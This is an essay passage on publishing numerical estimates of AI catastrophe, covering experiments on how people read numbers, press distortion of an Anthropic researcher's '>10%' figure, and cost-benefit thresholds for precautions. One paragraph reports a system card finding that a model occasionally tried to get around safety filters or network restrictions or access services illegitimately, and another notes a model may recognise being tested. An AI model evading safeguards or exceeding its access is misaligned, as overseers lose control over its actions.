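Yudkowsky's complaint about the collider talk was partly that invented figures made shaky reasoning look authoritative. Psychologists have tested similar claims about how people react. The most directly relevant experiments were about research abstracts, prices, ball games, unemployment and Covid-19. None used a message about AI, so applying their results to p(doom) requires the further assumption that people react similarly to messages about AI.

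### An equation that meant nothing

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recalls moving from pure mathematics to social science and finding people using mathematics in ways he thought illegitimate. Some added it to make a paper look impressive, and some uncritically assumed that the world had the same properties as their models. He suspected that readers did not challenge either practice.

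Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's. Each read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about how islanders in the Torres Strait share food, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Half the participants saw an extra sentence at the end of the food abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the criminal-record abstract. The sentence referred to a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation that Eriksson had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

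On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the one without. Each abstract had the equation half the time, so a preference for one of the topics would cancel out. The gain is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. With only 200 people, the true average gain could easily be anywhere from 2 to 8 points.

The gain depended on what people had studied.

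| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Mathematical training may have let some readers see that the equation was meaningless, but Eriksson didn't test this, and people in different fields also differ in other ways. The mathematically trained group of 69 is also too small to rule out a gain of two or three points.

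The extra sentence also told readers that the researchers had developed a model, and they might reasonably have given credit for the additional work. To separate this from the effect of the equation, Eriksson would have needed a third version with an irrelevant sentence that contained no mathematics. The effect may also not be specific to mathematics. Eriksson cites a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

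Unlike Eriksson's equation, the power-seeking theorems are meaningful, so a reader who is impressed by them isn't making the same mistake. A mathematician can check the proofs, but a mathematics degree doesn't help much in judging whether they apply to trained AI systems. The readers who resisted the equation might therefore be less able to spot the problem when a proof is valid but the premise connecting it to those systems is weak.

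### 2,611 miles or 2,600

In 2014 Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published experiments on how people interpret exact numbers. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants who saw other people's answers to questions judged those who gave exact answers, such as 2,611 miles, to be more confident than those who gave round ones, such as 2,600 miles. In another experiment, 163 people guessed prices in a paid game. They received suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63, and then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more exact suggestions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could exploit this.

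The participants' inference was reasonable. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed how people make estimates and found that more exact estimates tended to be more accurate and made with more confidence. Someone who says a trip took 49 minutes, for example, has probably looked at a clock. False precision misleads readers because they are usually right to trust exact figures more than round ones.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes earlier research finding that people take exactness as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted. Readers of AI risk estimates often can't tell whether it is warranted. A September 2026 article in The Irish Times mentions nine expert forecasters who gave a 30.5% probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. If 30.5% is an average of nine answers, one forecaster changing their answer by nine percentage points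 would move it by a whole point, so the final digit is meaningless. An attentive reader could work this out from the article, which gives the number of forecasters, but someone who saw only the percentage in a headline could not.

Participants in the price game did not choose between "10%" and "10.3%", and they had no strong views about what a household item should cost. People who already have an opinion about AI might give decimals less attention.

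### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

If exact figures make a speaker seem confident, a speaker who admits doubt might lose credibility, and some experiments support this. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more. By that standard, an AI forecaster would gain more credibility from saying 1% or 99% than from saying 15%.

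But an adviser can be confident about an uncertain forecast. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, separates the adviser's confidence from the forecast's uncertainty in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of them, people read advice before predicting the results of basketball or baseball games, and earned more if they were right. All the advice came from betting markets with a good record, but its wording varied. Some advisers just named the winner, while others gave a chance, such as "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game". Advisers who began with "I am not sure but" got worse ratings. Those who gave a percentage got better ratings than those who just named the winner, and saying "about 57%" made no difference. Advice that a team would "probably" win got worse ratings.

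When participants had to choose between an adviser who named winners and one who gave approximate chances, more than 80% chose the one who gave chances. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested advice that came with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value. In all but one of these follow-up studies, people followed this advice at least as much as advice without a range.

The contrast between "57%" and "probably" is some of the best evidence that stating a forecast as a number makes it more credible, because the two mean nearly the same thing about a ball game. But the percentages in these studies deserved some trust, since people had bet money on them. The studies don't show whether readers would trust a made-up percentage less.

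Sah et al. (2013) describe research in which an error damaged a confident witness's credibility far more than a hesitant one's. Overconfident advisers therefore do best when nobody can easily check their accuracy, as with forecasts of human extinction. More thoughtful readers may be harder to impress. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025), reflective people rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert.

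News reports are closer to the way most people encounter a p(doom). *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments on such reports, with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text said that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said, without a range, that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the three topics, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 for the bare figure, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the sentence about uncertainty.

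In the pooled data from the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the sentence lowered that trust by 0.21. The results were similar for migration, a subject on which many participants had strong opinions. The researchers also tested 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment on the BBC News website. Giving the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made it seem less certain but didn't measurably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

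Some results suggest that readers don't take in much of what a range tells them, which may limit how useful it is to publish one for AI risk. Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range and found no clear difference in how uncertain people thought the number was. The word "estimated" by itself didn't make a number seem any less certain.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up that used Covid-19 figures. In its first study, 10,519 participants in 12 countries read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, is more relevant to p(doom) because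 it included a forecast. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and others also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range didn't significantly reduce trust, but it also didn't make people think the forecast was more uncertain, even though the top of the range was almost three times the bottom. Perhaps they kept trusting the number because they ignored the range. If so, someone who reads "10%, with a range from 1% to 40%" may take in only the 10%.

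Kerr and colleagues also mention an experiment with the opposite result, in which giving a range for future Covid-19 deaths made people trust scientists less. So the effect of a range on trust is probably small but not always zero.

These studies tested what Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the number itself. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind it. Statisticians estimate unemployment from a survey and can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. For AI catastrophe, the main doubt is whether the evidence supports a number at all, and a range doesn't express that. Van der Bles and colleagues suggested studying how people respond to statements about the quality of the evidence. A good one to test would be the statement Lewis recommends, which says how resilient an estimate is.

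All these participants rated a text or an adviser, or made a small bet, and none had to write a law or set a budget. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by someone who makes population projections for local councils, reports that the planners who use these projections usually want one number for each year, partly because uncertainty is hard to explain to elected politicians. Planners may trust a range and still remove its upper and lower ends before passing it on.

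### What readers think "unlikely" means

A speaker could avoid numbers by calling extinction "unlikely", but people differ considerably in how they interpret such words, as van der Bles and colleagues note. David Budescu and colleagues studied this with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, readers tended to interpret the panel's phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than it intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

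If the same thing happens with AI risk, an expert who thinks extinction has a 3% chance might give readers a higher estimate by calling it "very unlikely" than by saying "3%", so words can exaggerate a risk as well as hide it.

*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* reports evidence that experts are more likely to use numbers when they want to tell the truth and words when they want to push the audience's beliefs in a particular direction. The researchers suggest that this is because words are vaguer. Stating a false number feels like lying, but a speaker can use "a serious possibility" for a wide range of probabilities without saying anything false. These findings give some reason to doubt that people choose numbers to impress.

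### Who said 10%, and by when?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment-science team, replied that Coxon was correct and added an estimate, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a probability.

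So the 10% figure comes from Hubinger, and the end-of-decade date comes from Coxon. In Hubinger's sentence, "it" refers back to the claim that AI "could kill all humans", so a literal reader might take him to mean a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. He more likely meant a 10% chance that it will. "More than 10%" is also only a minimum, so his credence could be 11% or 60%. According to GDN Online, he also called the risk from existing models low and didn't explain how extinction would happen.

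Several outlets reported both Hubinger's figure and his deadline, including Fortune (2026) and PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), although the PinkNews headline puts a paraphrase in quotation marks as if he had written it. The Irish Times, however, credited the figure to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, a description that fits Coxon much better than Hubinger. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, named Coxon as the source. The Substack politics newsletter hegemon left out the deadline, and Scribner's article for Axios left out the figure.

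| Version | Whose view | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | People building AI | None given | End of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | His own | More than 10% | Within a decade |
| The Irish Times | A "whistleblower" at Anthropic | More than 10% | 2030 |
| L'Express | Coxon | 10% | Within ten years |
| hegemon | Anthropic's alignment science lead | 10% | None given |
| Scribner | AI researchers | "Non-zero" | Next decade |

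The change of deadline makes the biggest difference. The Irish Times told its readers that there was a more than 10% chance of everyone being dead by the next football World Cup, less than four years away. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about 4% over the first four. If the risk is low now and rises as systems improve, as Hubinger seems to expect, the figure for 2030 would be lower still. A reader who believed the newspaper's version and assumed a constant risk would conclude that the chance over ten years was about 23%. The article ends by reassuring readers that humanity's odds of surviving to 2030 are "almost 90 per cent", which treats Hubinger's minimum as his best guess.

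The confusion is easy to understand. Coxon was the one who had resigned, and his post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger's reply supplied the number that the story lacked. Reporters also made ordinary mistakes. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* dates Coxon's thread to a Sunday, but he posted it on a Tuesday. These few articles can't establish how often the press gets such figures wrong, but they show that a percentage can look complete without its author or its deadline. A reader of L'Express would have no reason to suspect an error.

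The experiments on exact figures explain little about why "more than 10%" spread. It is a round number, and nobody presented it as the output of a model. Its authority came mostly from Hubinger's job. The *Financial Times* columnist Harford, who quoted the post correctly, found it unclear why it drew such a strong reaction when others in the field had been saying similar things for years. He suggested it might have been the timing, soon after AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, or perhaps the cheerful exclamation mark.

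Hegemon argues that people get an "illusion of precision" when they treat percentages for AI risk like lottery odds, but it does not object to the numbers if everyone understands that they express personal confidence. That condition is hard to meet when readers are used to percentages that come from counting.

A number can also alarm or reassure readers depending on who says it. In November 2023 the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). She replied that she had to stay an optimist and put it at about 15%. That is higher than the minimum in Hubinger's post, and close to the one-in-six chance of losing a round of Russian roulette. If she had said only that she was optimistic, her listeners couldn't have known how much danger she had in mind.

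## Whether to publish numerical estimates of AI catastrophe

Khan's optimistic 15% estimate bewildered experts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They think it illustrates how experts usually turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague impressions. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need for numbers if experts only want to signal that they are worried. They praise the bluntness of a one-sentence 2023 statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, although they strongly disagree with it. The statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and gave no probability.

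Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments acting on these figures. Forecasters don't owe anyone an explanation for odds that people are free to ignore, but a government that restricts what people may do has to explain why. If it relied on a forecast, the forecaster must provide that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. People who build on these models would certainly lose something, while the benefit would depend on a speculative risk. Telling them that the median expert said 3% wouldn't justify the restriction if nobody could explain why the figure was 3% and not 0.03%.

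Narayanan and Kapoor direct their warning at the people who receive forecasts of AI catastrophe. They don't object to forecasters publishing them as academic work, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. They do want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament did, and they advise policymakers to ignore surveys that just aggregate researchers' answers. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they write that they aren't accusing forecasters of intending to mislead anyone, and Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

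A reader of the essay compared forecasts of AI extinction to a hypothetical warning from many national security experts that there was a 5% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons in the coming year. No validated model would support the 5%, but a government would be reckless to ignore it. The lack of a validated model therefore isn't enough reason to disregard a warning. But the two warnings may not be equally well supported. Officials could question the security experts about Russian doctrine, troop movements and earlier crises, while Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters of AI extinction have no special evidence to offer.

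### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Several readers asked how anyone can know that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They also asked whether policies should be helpful when the risk is high, not only when it is negligible.

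In a footnote to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on advocates of policies that restrict freedom, because these advocates are using high estimates to justify the policies. The essay therefore discusses reasons the estimates may be too high and leaves out reasons they may be too low. If people used low estimates to justify restrictions, those estimates would need the same scrutiny.

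This is a good reason not to require opponents of a restriction to give their own probability. But it doesn't support the further claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is also a prediction about an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor left the argument for that claim to a later essay.

The burden of proof also depends on what we take as the default. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Aviation regulators require the maker of a new aircraft to show that it is safe, rather than waiting for critics to prove that it is dangerous. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who is sceptical of forecasts of AI doom, told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. On this view, an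 AI company that imposes this risk on other people is also acting on a controversial belief, that the risk is acceptable.

The aircraft comparison is limited because engineers can test a wing until it breaks, but nobody can run such a test for human extinction. Requiring AI developers to prove safety to the standard of aviation might amount to a ban, while requiring critics to prove the danger first might keep governments from acting until it was too late. We couldn't determine which of these mistakes is worse by estimating p(doom) more exactly.

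### What the figures do to public debate

Véliz thinks predictions about AI extinction are "all over the place because we are clueless", and concludes that we can't learn much about the world from them. Disagreement alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If ten people give ten different answers, at least nine are wrong, but one of the ten may still have good reasons. Véliz herself seems to think some estimates are better than others, since she suspects that the superforecasters' low estimates are closer to the truth than the higher ones.

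She also told The Irish Times that the forecasts can frighten people into paralysis, or into giving more power to people who promise safety and don't deserve that power. She suspects that some predictions of doom are partly marketing, and warns against companies that sell risk management while adding to the risk. These concerns are reasonable, but removing the numbers might not help much. Coxon's post, for example, contained no probability and still spread very widely.

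Harford points out that people make forecasts for many reasons besides wanting to know the future. Some forecasts are small talk, and others are bids for attention. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built his reputation by advertising the predictions that came true. Harford wonders whether swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI or to avoid them.

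Numerical estimates of AI catastrophe may have prompted a political reaction in September 2026. Axios reported that people outside the AI companies were taking the figures as a safety warning. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. But Americans were already unhappy about jobs, electricity bills and data centres, so we can't attribute the reaction to the estimates alone.

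### Does a decision contain a hidden number?

An employee of Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by pointing out that it contains forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would increase existential risk and that good policies are compatible with a range of estimates, but they don't say by how much or what range. Without numbers, readers can't tell how far they disagree with these claims.

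The reply's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021 *Foreign Policy* said that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34%. On 28 January President Biden spoke of a "distinct possibility", and the forecast was 45%. Al Jazeera published an article on 9 February saying that Russia would not invade. Two days later the forecast jumped to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Someone following the percentages could see the danger growing, which was hard to tell from the verbal predictions. But this is one success chosen after the event. The forecasters also had new evidence every week and an answer within three months, and they can't expect either for extinction from AI.

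The reply also uses numbers to show why two people react differently to the same news. In its example, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the other at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

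The first person's numbers are inconsistent, which we can see only because she stated them. Before the attack, her probability of catastrophe had to be at least as high as her probability that the attack would happen and be followed by a catastrophe. This second probability was 1% × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million she started with.

Marcus argues that being unable to estimate a risk well doesn't protect us from it. Nobody can say how likely synthetic biology is to kill us all, but he thinks we should still take precautions. He adds that the people who ridiculed climate warnings half a century ago turned out to be wrong. Marcus is right that a risk can be large even if nobody can measure it, but it can also be tiny, and plenty of other warnings have deserved ridicule. His argument therefore doesn't tell us how much to spend on precautions.

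Some people argue that any decision about precautions against AI catastrophe implies an estimate of the risk, so refusing to give one only hides it. If a precaution would be worth taking at any risk above 5%, a government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were below 5%.

When a government rejects a precaution against AI catastrophe, its decision reveals at most an upper limit on the probability it assigns to the catastrophe, and only if it was comparing expected costs and benefits. It may instead have thought that voters would resist the measure or that the state had no right to impose it. The philosopher Dominic Roser thinks we always have probabilities, but he rejects forms of cost-benefit analysis that leave out people's rights. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* points out that theories of ideally rational agents don't straightforwardly imply that real people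 should assign explicit probabilities. Still, it would be useful for the government to work out how low the risk would have to be for its decision to make sense.

### When the number changes the decision

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A government can pay C for a measure that reduces the expected loss by a fraction r. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government faces C + p(1 − r)L. The measure is worth taking if it costs less than it saves, which means prL > C, or

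p > C/(rL)

For example, suppose the loss would be $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and the measure would reduce that loss by 10%. The measure then saves $10 trillion if there would otherwise be a catastrophe. If the measure costs $500 billion, it is worth taking when the risk is above 5%. If it costs $10 billion, the threshold is 0.1%.

The table applies the rule to three answers from the 2022 tournament: the median superforecaster's 0.38%, the median AI expert's 3%, and the 12% that a quarter of the AI experts exceeded.

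| Cost | Reduction in loss | Threshold | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 0.1% | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| $100 billion | 10% | 1% | Reject it | Take it | Take it |
| $500 billion | 10% | 5% | Reject it | Reject it | Take it |
| $500 billion | 50% | 1% | Reject it | Take it | Take it |
| $500 billion | 1% | 50% | Reject it | Reject it | Reject it |

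Three people whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe (p) differ by a factor of 30 would all buy the $10 billion measure, so they needn't settle their disagreement first. They would disagree about the $500 billion measure if it reduced the loss by 10%, but they would all reject it if it reduced the loss by only 1%. People argue about p far more than about the fraction by which a measure reduces the loss (r), even though an error in r changes the threshold by the same factor.

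The measure might even make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would. If they are right, r is negative and no probability of catastrophe could justify the restrictions. Two people who agree that p is 12% could therefore want opposite policies because they disagree about r.

The rule also requires a value for L, and $100 trillion is far too low for human extinction. For someone who considers extinction a thousand times worse than that, the threshold for the $500 billion measure that reduces the loss by 10% would be 0.005%. At that threshold, all three forecasters would support the measure, and so would someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000.

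Narayanan and Kapoor worry that cost-benefit analysis can make preventing extinction everyone's top priority at almost any probability, because the harm may seem infinite if it includes all the future lives that extinction would prevent. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Readers replied that many people who worry about AI don't think the probability is tiny, and that it is sensible to guard a nuclear power plant against a one-in-10,000 chance of failure.

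A 10% risk of catastrophe can justify precautions even if the loss would be finite. But if a rule called for precautions against any risk above one in a billion, nobody could tell whether the true risk was above that threshold. We also couldn't rule out that a precaution would itself increase the risk by one in a billion, so the rule would no longer favour taking it over doing nothing.

The rule also assumes that a dollar gained by one person cancels out a dollar lost by another, while Narayanan and Kapoor think uneven costs make it more important for a government to explain its reasons. It leaves out the wish to avoid very bad outcomes even at a high price. It also counts only one benefit. Better protection against hacking, for instance, might pay for itself by preventing ordinary theft, and would then be worth having at any p. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies of this kind, but a government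 that adopted no others would miss a measure that was well worth $500 billion if the risk was 12%.

Finally, the rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government could also pay for research first. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 12%, and the measure costs $500 billion and reduces the $100 trillion loss by 10%. The measure would lose $400 billion on average if the risk is 1% and gain $700 billion if it is 12%, so buying it immediately is worth $150 billion. If the government learned the correct risk before deciding, it would buy the measure only at 12%, and its expected gain would be half of $700 billion, or $350 billion. The information would therefore be worth up to $200 billion. But research might not settle the question in time, given how few people changed their minds in the tournament.

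Aryeh Englander, whose approach Marcus describes, would use this kind of analysis to decide whether further work on p(doom) is worthwhile. He admits that choosing the thresholds is a much harder question, which he is still trying to answer.

### The costs of writing a number down

Michael Aird supports using probabilities, but his *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (2020) lists seven possible downsides. Using them may take time, leave out things people know but can't put into words, encourage overconfidence, make further research look less valuable, mislead people who choose the best-looking option, anchor readers, and damage reputations.

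His example of knowledge that a model can leave out is a true story. A fire lieutenant and his crew were fighting what seemed to be a kitchen fire when he became so uneasy that he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed just as they were leaving, because the fire was in the basement. The lieutenant believed he had extrasensory perception, but a researcher who questioned him found that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. If the lieutenant had relied on a formula, he would probably have left out the noise level.

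Intuition of this kind develops when the same cues reliably precede the same events and people quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody has had such practice with AI catastrophes. Aird thinks explicit models may often do better than intuition when people lack this practice, so the fire example is a poor reason to trust a gut feeling about extinction over a written estimate.

An analyst who chooses the option with the highest estimate tends to overestimate its value, a problem called the optimizer's curse. Suppose two policies would each save 10,000 lives, but her estimate for each is equally likely to be 5,000 too high or 5,000 too low, independently of the other. In three cases out of four, the higher estimate is 15,000, so on average she expects the policy she chooses to save 12,500 lives, 2,500 more than it will. Someone who compares policies without numbers can make the same mistake,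 but it is harder for others to notice and correct.

Aird is also unsure whether numbers make people more overconfident. A forecaster who uses numbers can at least give a wide range and test how much the result depends on each assumption. Anchoring and damage to reputation seem more serious to him, but mainly as reasons not to publish. Jason Schukraft of Rethink Priorities, for example, declined to publish probabilities that various invertebrates are sentient. He expected readers to remember only the numbers, and he feared that scientists would take his organisation less seriously. He still thought researchers should record their own estimates privately, so they could see how their views changed. Aird agrees that caveats would reduce the anchoring without removing it.

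Schukraft could avoid anchoring readers by withholding his numbers because few other estimates existed. But others have already published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, such as Hubinger's "more than 10%", and a forecaster who withholds a number leaves readers with only those. This weakens the case for not publishing, particularly for a forecaster with good reasons for a different figure.

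### Words, thresholds and scenarios

AI companies often rate risks in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses the risk that the company's models will substantially enable significant harm through misaligned actions, meaning actions contrary to what people intend. It calls this risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", but gives no probability.

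The same label has covered different levels of risk. Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, which it released before Mythos Preview, "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also calls the alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. So Anthropic thinks the risk has increased, but readers can't tell whether it rose from, say, 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 or from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

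The Opus 5 card also calls the catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible" with safeguards in place. That presumably means a higher risk than "very low", but it could be twice as high or a hundred times as high.

Readers also need to know which risk an estimate covers. Hubinger's "more than 10%" referred to all AI over the next decade, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's "very low" rating for its own models. The Opus 4.6 report covered harm the model might cause through its own actions and excluded cases where deliberate human misuse is central.

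Verbal claims can also be overconfident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's reassurance about that model went further than the evidence supported. The tests may not measure what they are meant to, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and very similar models judge its behaviour. The essay doesn't conclude that the model is unsafe. The same criticism would apply if Anthropic had given a probability such as 0.1%, but a number would have made it easier to ask where the confidence came from.

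Anthropic publishes some numbers based on counting. In fewer than 0.01% of the Opus 5 outputs it monitored internally, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic doesn't consider these attempts a significant risk because the model was trying to complete a user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Using this frequency to estimate the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how the two are related, which nobody has measured.

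Another approach is to set capability thresholds in advance and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. Developers can test for such abilities today without first agreeing on p(doom).

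But deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident about the lower threshold, so as a precaution it treats Opus 5 as having crossed it. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers stronger. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was weaker in practice and hadn't crossed the higher threshold, partly because of a small experiment that gave each model 24 hours to plan a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17, and another delivered none because the model got stuck checking its own work.

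Thresholds also leave out how many people would try to misuse a model, how many would succeed, and how much harm would follow. The people who choose a threshold still need some assumption about these to justify setting it at one level of ability rather than another.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting milestones, such as AI's performance on tests or its effect on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They also describe how a milestone can mislead. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. For this question, matching human intelligence meant doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought the definition was so weak that the forecast meant little for policy.

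Scenarios can describe how a catastrophe might happen, which a single probability leaves out. Harford retells a story about planners at a large manufacturer of mainframe computers who forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still been little help, because they hadn't seriously considered whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Similarly, two people with a p(doom) of 10% might expect completely different disasters, so one might want limits on autonomous agents and the other better defences against engineered viruses.

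Scenarios about survival can be just as useful. Humanity might survive because technical obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, because governments ban the research, because powerful systems have harmless goals, or because people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. Each would justify different preparations. But readers can't learn from a scenario how likely it is, and vivid details can make it seem more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely. A government with money for only one precaution needs some way to compare the scenarios.

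The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly describes evidence and disagreement in words. It doesn't give its own probability of a loss of control over AI. This avoids presenting one number as the consensus of people who don't agree. But without numbers, readers can't tell whether the experts' estimates range from 1% to 2% or from 0.01% to 50%, and only the wider range would affect most of the decisions in the table above.

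A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by publishing a range with reasons. She might put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% to 12% if governments do no more than they do now, and then explain what would have to be true at each end. Readers could see that she would support the $10 billion measure and that her range doesn't settle the $500 billion one. People often arrive at an estimate first and explain it afterwards, so her reasons might not be what produced the numbers, but readers could still examine them. Narayanan and Kapoor were able to criticise the forecasts in the 2022 tournament as speculation because the organisers had published the forecasters' explanations along with the percentages.
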